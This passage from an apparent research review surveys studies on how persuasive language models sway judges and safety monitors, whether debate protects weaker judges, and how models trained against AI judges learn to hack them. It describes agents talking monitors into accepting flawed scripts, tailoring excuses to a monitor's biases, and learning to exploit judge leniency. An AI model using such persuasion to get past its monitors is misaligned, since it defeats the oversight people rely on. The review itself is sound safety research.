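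Familiarity seems to affect how persuasive a model is, but the direction varies. On remarks about which it wavered, GPT-OSS moved by 0.67 for a copy of itself and by no more than 0.21 for any other company's model. Llama 70B moved more for unfamiliar models. A company choosing a monitor from the agent's own model family therefore can't assume that this makes the monitor either easier or harder to persuade.

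The explanations themselves also mattered. GPT-OSS wrote 23 words on average, while Llama 70B wrote 7 and often just restated its label. When the researchers swapped the explanations, so that each judge read its own reasoning as if the other model had written it, both still leaned towards what GPT-OSS had written, even though GPT-OSS is less than a third of Llama's size. The experiment doesn't show whether its explanations were better argued or just longer.

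Judges were sometimes right to yield. The researchers also compared the final labels with the correct ones, and found that a second opinion mostly helped on sarcasm and generally did harm on sentiment, the easy task. Small judges gained more from large speakers than large judges gained from small ones, which is consistent with judges sometimes following better advice.

The master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) compared four sizes of model from an older Qwen generation, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played a character with a given background, and one tried to convince another about propaganda statements. Roy measured how much the listener's answers to five questions changed after the argument, with zero meaning no change.

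The speaker's size made little difference to how persuasive it was. The largest speaker was slightly worse than the smallest at persuading the smallest listener. The listener's size mattered a lot, but the effect did not rise or fall steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model was the most easily persuaded, while the 14-billion-parameter model was hardly persuaded by any speaker. Roy suggests that a mid-sized model can follow a complex argument but lacks the settled beliefs to resist it. If so, a mid-sized model would make the worst monitor.

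Four models from one family are too few to establish this. The measure also counts any change in the listener's view as persuasion, even if the listener becomes more sure of its original position. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in a later Qwen generation, where the larger model was easier to persuade. They subjected six models to up to four rounds of persuasion against correct answers and gave each a robustness score out of 100, which falls with every correct answer the model abandons. Qwen 7B scored 49.3, Qwen 72B 32.5 and Llama 70B 21.7. The smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, abandoned its correct answers almost at once and scored 3.5. A very small judge looks like a bad choice in this test, but among the larger models size is a poor guide to robustness.

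### When the speaker sets out to persuade

The speakers in the two-round study were only giving their opinions. They were not told to win, and they had no second chance if the judge disagreed. An untrusted model could be trying to get its script accepted, and it might have several chances.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, gave the speaker a goal and started from an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, which explains how a speaker can steer even a perfectly rational listener by choosing which information to reveal. Suppose 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are sound, and a buyer will take a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. With no information, he buys nothing. If the dealer reveals which cars are sound, the buyer takes those 30. But the dealer can arrange an inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and also 30 of the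 70 faulty ones. The buyer knows how the inspection works, so he correctly concludes that a car that passes has a 50% chance of being sound, and he buys all 60.

The theory explains why a good reasoner isn't automatically safe from persuasion. For the experiment, Cheng and You took 475 test items from collections of human arguments on disputed topics. The speaker tried to move a judge towards supporting a claim, and the judge chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". A gain of 1 means the judge moved one position on average. The judge was always Llama-3.1-8B, so differences in the results came from the speakers.

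With one message, nobody achieved much. The best speaker, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.23, and several others gained almost nothing. Over three rounds the speakers separated clearly:

| Speaker | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
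| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A gain of 1.27 is about a fifth of the scale's range. The larger models also varied their messages more as the rounds went on, which may partly explain why they kept making progress.

In Cheng and You's results, persuasiveness tracks general capability better than model size, though they conclude that it improves with size. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B but gained only 0.02 more over three rounds. The big gains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable models in the group. Training a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters to persuade also raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, and the improvement largely carried over to judges it hadn't trained against.

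Most of these comparisons use one judge, however. Cheng and You also tested DeepSeek-R1 and the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama on two more judges, and the results show that how much more persuasive the stronger model is depends on the judge.

| Judge | Small speaker, one message | DeepSeek-R1, one message | Small speaker, three rounds | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
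| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

Every speaker swayed the Mistral judge. A single message from a very small model moved it by 1.21, which left little room for a more capable model to move it further. A single message from the same small model did not move the Llama judge, but over three rounds DeepSeek-R1 moved that judge six times as far as the small model did.

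If a company tests its monitor against last year's agent, one note at a time, and the agent never persuades it, the company has still learned almost nothing about how the monitor would fare against a much more persuasive agent with time to argue. The Llama judge would have passed the same kind of test.

The claims were matters of opinion, so the experiment still can't show that capable models are better at defending falsehoods. DeepSeek-R1 may have gained more because it found better arguments for positions that a reasonable judge could accept. Models can also sway people. Cheng and You cite earlier controlled tests in which models' persuasive arguments rated about as highly as human-written ones.

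### Giving up a correct answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether a judge has been persuaded of a wrong one. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, introduced DuET-PD, a test of whether a model resists bad arguments and accepts good ones. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions, some on academic and professional subjects and some on safety. If a model answered correctly, it then faced three misleading appeals in a row, and if it answered incorrectly, it got three appeals for the right answer. The researchers repeated the question after each appeal but left this check out of the conversation history.

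GPT-4o was the strongest of the nine models. It answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and was still right on only 27.32% of all the questions after three misleading appeals, so it abandoned about half of its correct answers. The paper describes the 27.32% as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct stance, which makes the result sound worse than it was. On the safety questions, GPT-4o gave up only 12% of its correct answers.

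Weaker judges fared much worse. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97% of its correct answers on the knowledge questions. It also accepted 99% of the corrections, so it was hardly weighing the arguments and just followed the last speaker. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the corrections, compared with a 51% rate of wrong changes, which suggests it could partly tell good arguments from bad. Its firmness on safety questions also made it resist valid corrections, and it accepted only 26% of them.

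These results measure how easily models are persuaded. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the appeals in advance, so GPT-4o lost half its correct answers mainly to a weaker model's arguments. This is evidence against the simple view that the stronger model prevails, but the test doesn't show how much more persuasive a stronger speaker would have been.

The test does suggest that a better speaker would help only if the judge doesn't already give way to any speaker. For the seven smaller open models, repeating a wrong answer succeeded 76% of the time, and adding reasons or evidence gave no improvement. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repetition succeeded 32% of the time and an appeal to evidence 41%. These more capable judges resisted more, and were the only ones that evidence swayed more often than repetition did. The behaviour of the Mistral and Llama judges above fits this pattern.

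Newer judges weren't always better at resisting persuasion. On the safety questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 75% of its correct answers, while its predecessor gave up 44%. Successive versions of Llama and Mistral showed the same trend. Tan and colleagues suspect that training models to please users has made them too agreeable, though they didn't test this. A company that upgrades its monitor might therefore get one that reads code better but is easier to persuade.

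Training can also make a model harder to sway, so susceptibility isn't fixed by a model's size. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist, it gave up fewer than 1% of its correct answers on the safety questions but also refused nearly every correction. Training it both to resist misleading appeals and to accept corrections cut the share of correct answers it gave up from 94% to 14%, and it still accepted 70% of corrections. This balanced training worked much less well on the knowledge questions, where the model still gave up 74% of its correct answers.

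### Who seems to be speaking

Some of this yielding may be politeness towards a user, and some may be a response to the argument. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) separated the two by presenting the same disagreement in different ways. It paired a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one version, the first model received that reasoning as a user's reply in conversation. In the other, it read both answers side by side and judged which was better.

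Seven of the eight models changed sides more often in conversation than when comparing the two answers. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, did worse in the comparison. When its original answer was correct, Llama-3.3-70B abandoned it 80% of the time in conversation and 43% of the time in the comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 24% and 13%. A user's bare assertion that another answer was right could be more persuasive than a full page of reasoning, which is hard to explain unless the models were partly deferring to the user.

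A monitor normally reads the agent's note as part of a record rather than replying to the agent as a user. The side-by-side figures are therefore probably the better guide to monitoring, and figures from conversations, such as those in DuET-PD, may overstate the danger. The danger is still large, because the models in Kim and Khashabi's comparison gave up between 13% and 56% of their correct answers even when nobody was pressing them to change.

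The quality of the arguments mattered as well as how they were presented. Another model scored both arguments in 319 of the conversations. When the challenger won, its reasoning was slightly better on average, and when it lost, the original reasoning was clearly better. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the judges weren't simply giving in. But a capable model could exploit this if it can make its reasoning for a false answer look better than honest reasoning for the true one.

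### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than they appear to. Both Laustsen et al. and Cheng and You used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B as speakers, and neither found the larger model much more persuasive. The evidence for a capability effect comes from DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, none of which were tested in the two-round study. That study shows that size poorly predicts persuasiveness among mid-range open models. It can't rule out an effect among more capable models, which are the ones companies want to oversee.

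The number of rounds explains much of the rest. In Cheng and You's data, changing the speaker altered the gain from a single message by at most 0.22, while changing the judge altered it by up to 1.25. After three rounds, the gain varied more across speakers (a range of 1.04) than across judges (0.75). The comparison is rough because it covers seven speakers but only three judges, but it suggests that the result of a brief exchange depends mostly on the judge and that the speaker's ability matters more as the exchange goes on. The speaker's ability may therefore matter more when an agent can resubmit a rejected script with a new explanation than when it can attach only one note to one script.

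Whether a model is trying to persuade probably matters too, although no study here isolates this. Llama 70B's seven-word explanations show how persuasive it is when it isn't trying, and a model can be far better at a task than its default behaviour suggests. The finding that small models persuade as well as large ones may therefore hold for honest disagreement but not for deliberate persuasion. Even a small model can evidently persuade a correct monitor of an honest mistake. The risk from a dishonest model depends on how persuasive it is when it tries its hardest.

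A better test would use the same judge throughout, give speakers of widely varying capability several rounds each, and count only cases where they argued for something false. Consultancy experiments provide such cases. The test would also need more than seven speakers, because seven is too few to fit the kind of curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to their oversight games.

In a direct test on safety monitors, the most capable of three agent models succeeded 43% of the time when it could justify its actions. That rate is high enough to take persuasion seriously as a threat to real monitoring, but a test of only three agents is weak evidence that capability was the cause.

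## Whether hearing an opponent protects a weaker judge

An agent that can keep arguing for its script may persuade a monitor that a single note wouldn't. Supporters of debate would have the monitor also hear from a second model that argues against the script. In experiments with judges in place of monitors, debate has usually produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed. Debate has a weaker record against having the judge decide without hearing any arguments.

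A company can always withhold the agent's note from the monitor, so an opponent is worth adding only if the monitor does better when it sees both sides' arguments than when it sees neither.

### A story the judge could not read

The most encouraging results are from 2024 and involve models that are now long out of date. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two debaters argue over questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. The researchers assigned each debater one of the two possible answers to each question. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story. A program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge could rely on those without seeing the rest of the text.

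| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive. A speaker wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

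The two results are consistent. In debate, models were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. A skilled debater with the right answer can find the passage that settles the question, while an equally skilled opponent can find only passages that don't quite support the wrong answer. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one speaker, extra skill helped speakers with wrong answers more. Khan and colleagues suspect that this is because developers had already trained the models to be honest, so they argued well for true answers from the start and had more room to improve at defending false ones.

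So a more persuasive agent does not necessarily impair its monitor's judgment, provided that its opponent is equally persuasive. In practice, when human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations.

However, the judges' only handicap by design was that they couldn't read the story. A monitor can usually read the script but may still fail to understand it. The results also depend on the program that checked quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right. In the backup case, the agent's claim that the storage system verifies every copy is like an unverified quotation unless the monitor can inspect the storage system.

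### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions. Most of these sets covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science and had no hidden text, so the judge saw the same question as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models took turns as judge.

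Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. But when there was no hidden text, it did little better than letting the judge answer alone:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | worse |

The benefit of persuasive debaters also shrank. Stronger debaters still led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when there was a hidden text, but made little difference without one. One would expect this if much of the benefit in the story experiment came from giving the judge information it lacked.

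Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On questions without hidden text, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges tended to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting right ones.

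That small drawback would be a serious problem for a monitor, because nearly all scripts are fine. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 scripts a week, one of which is bad, and an opponent has to argue against every script. If the opponent persuades the monitor to flag only 5% of the good scripts, that makes about 50 false alarms, enough to take up all the time of a team that can review 50 cases a week. The opponent therefore has to be allowed to report that a script is fine.

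### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model plays both the proposer and its opponent, the critic. The proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The critic checks the solution and is free to tell the judge that it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is right. The consultancy version leaves out the critic, but the proposer still defends its own solution, so it doesn't have to argue for an answer it would reject.

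The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead of simple accuracy, because a judge can get high accuracy by approving everything. If 70 out of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 70% accurate but catches no mistakes. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score is high only if the judge finds most solutions of that kind and rarely mistakes others for them. The judge that approves everything gets 82 points for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, which averages to 41.

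Debate improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The table also shows how often judges worked through the solution themselves rather than relying on the other models.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, without a critic | Judge checks, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
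| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% and 65% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% and 59% | 1.4, not significant | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% and 52% | −0.2, not significant | 61–67% | 25–53% |

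Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A proposer's unopposed arguments made judges more likely to approve in general, while the critic gave judges specific reasons not to, such as an input on which the program would fail.

How large these gains are depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Debate scored about the same under both prompts, but consultancy did better under the simpler one. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with that prompt, so those two gains could also be smaller than they look.

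### What made a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions, both of which they think have to hold.

To help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a stronger model isn't always better at this. Qwen3.5-35B solves 65% of the programming tasks and Qwen3-4B solves 52%, a larger gap than in the Qwen pairing that did benefit. Yet as a critic, Qwen3.5-35B was only 0.7 points better than Qwen3-4B at classifying solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, so in both pairings the judge had almost nothing to learn from the critic.

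The important factor was whether the critic checked solutions better than the judge did. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough either, since this was true of every debater model. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time.

The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. Suppose a critic reports that the new backup script skips the restore test on line 40. The judge will find the problem if it looks at line 40, but if it only summarises the critic's concern and the agent's explanation, it will choose whichever sounds better.

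Adding a critic seems to have led the gpt-oss judge to do much less checking of its own. Without a critic, the judge worked through the solution in 67% of the reviewed verdicts when it saw only the solution, and in 82% when it also read the proposer's arguments. With a critic, it did so in 16% after a single statement from each side and in 31% after a full debate.

The judge's verdicts got no worse, probably because the gpt-oss critic was about as accurate as the judge, and replacing one opinion with another of the same quality doesn't lower accuracy on average. A dishonest critic would change that, because a monitor that stops checking once it has a second opinion is only as safe as the source of that opinion. These experiments never included a critic that was trying to mislead.

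This gap in the evidence also affects the successful pairings. In those, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a company that trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly with nearly the same results. But the critic was the same model as the proposer, so in a monitoring scheme it would be untrusted too, and the company would rely on the monitor's checks to catch its false claims. Judges in these pairings did check almost everything, which is promising, but nobody tested whether those checks would expose a critic that deliberately approved a bad solution.

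Five pairings are also very few, as Elasky and colleagues point out. The two conditions were either both present or both absent in every pairing, so the experiment can't show that both are necessary. A good critic might be enough by itself, or careful checking might just be a sign of a more capable judge. The three pairings that benefited also had the most capable models. The figures for checking on the programming tasks come from only about 20 transcripts for each type of right or wrong verdict.

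In the successful pairings, the critic needed to speak only once, since verdicts after one statement from each side matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no clear benefit from three rounds over one. In the experiments on unopposed persuasion, by contrast, the strongest speakers made most of their progress in later rounds. If the debate results hold for monitors, a company could limit the agent to one note and the critic to one reply.

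### Claims the judge can't check

Programming problems suit debate because a judge can test a critic's objection for itself. Carro and colleagues instead used factual claims about ten fairly obscure scientific developments. For example, a judge had to decide whether the supercomputer Frontier, which became the first public machine of its class in 2022, ran at a billion billion calculations a second or a thousandth of that speed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. The judges had no documents to consult and no program to verify quotations, so they relied on what they knew and on how convincing the debaters were.

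Each judge answered before the debate, having heard neither side, and again afterwards, having heard both. The comparison between these two answers is the one that matters for monitors.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | no |
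| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People gained the most from hearing the debate, and GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer errors. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after the debate, although the drop could be chance. It also did worse after consultancy, falling significantly from 84.38% to 76.56%. Hearing an opponent gave this judge little or no protection, and it did best when it heard neither a debate nor a consultant.

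Gemma's result is the most worrying for anyone who plans to use a small, cheap monitor. Before the debate it answered correctly almost three-quarters of the time, but afterward it did no better than a coin toss. A judge would score about the same if it ignored its own knowledge and followed the arguments without being able to tell which were better.

The human result also calls for caution, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and part of its gain may just be recovery from a bad start. The people who heard a single consultant began ten points higher, at 51.25%, and ended at 48.75%. The debate group's percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people. If that was the sample size, the whole gain was 15 more right answers. Debate appears to have helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

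People also had more room to improve than the models, which already knew most of the answers, probably from their training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change a judge's mind.

### Starting from a false belief

To test this, Carro and colleagues instructed some of the model judges to adopt a general belief that was either true or false, such as that nobody has yet built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then had to choose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research that came to nothing. With some smaller models, they also added a personal background to the instructions or adjusted the model's internal activity to strengthen the belief.

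The instructions had a strong effect. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 91% of the time before the debate if it had received the true view, and 13% if it had received the false one. Taken together, its answers hardly changed after either debate or consultancy, but the averages hide opposite movements:

| What Claude Sonnet 4 heard | Right answers with a true belief, before and after | Right answers with a false belief, before and after |
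|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |

A consultant pulled the judge away from its starting view, whether that view was right or wrong. In a debate, one of the two speakers always supported the judge's starting view, and the judge moved slightly further towards it. So hearing an opponent helped protect this model from being talked out of correct verdicts, but also made it less likely to correct wrong ones.

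In the backup example, this would be good news if the monitor had already noticed that the restore test was missing. The critic would support the monitor's judgment, and the agent's note would be less likely to change it. If the monitor had read the script and thought it was fine, the agent's note would give it a reason to ignore the critic, so debate would help least when the monitor had missed the problem and most needed help.

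The effect wasn't universal. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from being right 3.5% of the time to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their method. They instructed judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false view might have been unpersuaded, or might just have been playing its assigned role. Without any assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 lost correct answers in debates too, which suggests that its protection came at least partly from the instructions.

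### People with real beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, avoided the problem of acting by recruiting 34 people who already held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were already sceptics. These people judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with relevant sources to cite, and the judges could ask it questions.

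Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. The benefit of hearing an opponent was clearest among people with mainstream views, who were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy because the consultant often talked them out of correct answers. For sceptics, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

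When the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge kept the correct answer in only 49% of 140 sessions. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, the judge accepted the correction 75% of the time. GPT-4o behaved much like this as a judge in the earlier test of misleading appeals. People can evidently be swayed this way too, so passing a monitor's cases to human reviewers wouldn't remove the problem if the reviewers also read the agent's unopposed note.

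Rahman and colleagues then used models as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o got 69.8% right, about as well as people did. It did better, getting up to 78.5% right, when its instructions described a person with a particular background and set of beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 70.7% right after debates, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy.

That 19-point gap may mostly reflect how badly Qwen copes with an unopposed speaker, rather than how much debate helps a weak judge. The gap implies that Qwen got only about 52% right after consultancy, when a judge that believed every consultant would get 50%. When Carro and colleagues compared the same small Qwen model's answers before and after a debate, the debate didn't help.

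### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons are separated. Judges have usually done better after hearing two sides than after hearing one, though Claude Sonnet 4 and two of Elasky and colleagues' five judges showed no clear improvement. Results vary much more when hearing two sides is compared with hearing none, and the studies offer several possible reasons.

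One explanation is that debate needs claims the judge can check. The story experiment had verified quotations, the COVID-19 debaters cited sources, and a judge can work through a program or a puzzle. The models that gained least were judging obscure facts from memory. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gpt-oss judge could have checked the same programming solutions as the larger Qwen judge and mostly didn't, while people in the experiment with obscure facts improved without being able to check anything. Checkable claims probably help a judge that already tends to check, and people may have other ways of noticing a weak argument.

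The rules about who argues for what could also matter. In most of the experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend something false. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, and their judges caught more wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. But model judges gained most in the story experiment, which had assigned sides, and two pairings gained nothing even though the critic was free to agree. Letting an opponent agree seems to affect how many right answers judges reject more than whether the opponent helps at all.

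Assigning sides creates another difficulty, because a model may argue less well for a position it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with 145 opinion questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their views several times in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four won more often when they defended their own view.

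If that holds for facts, experiments that assign sides make debate look safer than it is, because the debater given the false answer usually knows it is false and argues at a disadvantage. An agent that sincerely considered restore tests a waste of time would not have this disadvantage when defending the backup script, and an agent that had practised deception might not either.

However, debaters defending their own view may have won because the judge already agreed with them. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating it. Models trained on similar text may well share many moral opinions, so a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. When GPT-5 compared single arguments with the writers' identities hidden, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's own view and rated them as clearer and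 more relevant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that models are worse at defending what they don't believe.

Another result from the same experiment is more directly relevant to monitors. When the models could choose a side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with them, they often switched to the side the judge would favour. They rarely switched without the description. An agent that knows its monitor could similarly choose the excuse the monitor is most inclined to accept. An opponent would then have to argue against the monitor's own assumptions as well as the agent.

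The remaining explanation is the judge's ability. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debating skill, and the smallest models have generally gained nothing from debate or done worse with it. In their 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither much weaker than the debaters nor almost their equal. This would explain why both Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse. But if Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit, GPT-5.2 should have been too, since it is newer and generally stronger, yet it improved. People don't fit easily either, since Carro and colleagues assume that the gap between judge and debaters was largest for them.

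General ability may be the wrong thing to measure. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task even for a capable model. The habit of checking, which clearly separated Elasky and colleagues' judges, could explain why GPT-5.2 gained from debate and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't. But nobody has measured that habit in those two models on the same debates. On obscure facts, a judge may also have little to check except whether each side's story is consistent.

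## What happens when the stronger model is trained against its judge

In the debates described so far, the models argued with the skill they already had. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many questions. If the judge scores a bad answer too highly, the harm goes beyond one wrong verdict, because the model learns to produce similar answers and the judge gets more chances to repeat the mistake.

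Even a rare error can take over this way. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a type of error the judge always misses, and that the judge approves two-thirds of the other answers. Suppose too that each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to how often the judge approves them. Answers with that error then make up 37% of the total after 10 rounds and 97% after 20, even though the judge has not become any worse.

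### Which errors a model picks up

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that the effect of training a model against a judge depends on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. In 814 training runs, they taught two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. One artificial grader approved an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. By the end of training, it approved about 84% of the wrong answers the model gave to its training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those it gave to new questions. The model had memorised particular wrong answers that the grader approved.

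A judge's doubts about a whole category had a much wider effect. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. One judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model declined to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training. In a controlled version, changing only the 12 verdicts from approval to rejection raised the share of these capitals it declined to name from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges did similar damage because the judges shared the same doubt.

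That judge was too strict, but the backup agent could presumably pick up a judge's leniency in the same way. The agent would learn little it could reuse from a judge that misread scripts at random. But if the judge were slightly too lenient about scripts that drop a check, the agent could learn to drop checks.

### Approval without accuracy

When a model hacks its judge, the judge's approval rises while accuracy falls or does not rise. Researchers need an independent source of right answers to detect this, so most of these experiments use mathematics. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school-level problems. The share of solutions that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at 20%.

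*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared several judges on similar problems. The table shows how a very small model, with half a billion parameters, did on 200 problems it hadn't trained on.

| Judge | Solutions the judge approved, before and after | Solutions that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
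| Llama-3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The flat result in the last row may be due more to the model than to the judge, because rewarding the same model using the true answers didn't measurably help it either. That explanation doesn't apply to the collapses in the upper rows.

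Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The judge's size advantage over the model predicted this less well. One judge six times the size of its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge five times the size of its model. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two influences. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas monitors are usually smaller than the models they monitor.

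### A weaker judge with and without a critic

In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge was not updated during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

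Training a stronger model against a weaker judge imitates a company that uses its current model to train the next one. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect companies to do this because no program can score qualities such as whether code will be easy to maintain.

In the simplest version, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes became the solver's reward. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model was trained as both solver and critic. In a third version, an answer checker replaced the judge, which showed roughly how well the solver could do with perfect rewards. In the other two versions, the researchers used the true answers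 only for measurement.

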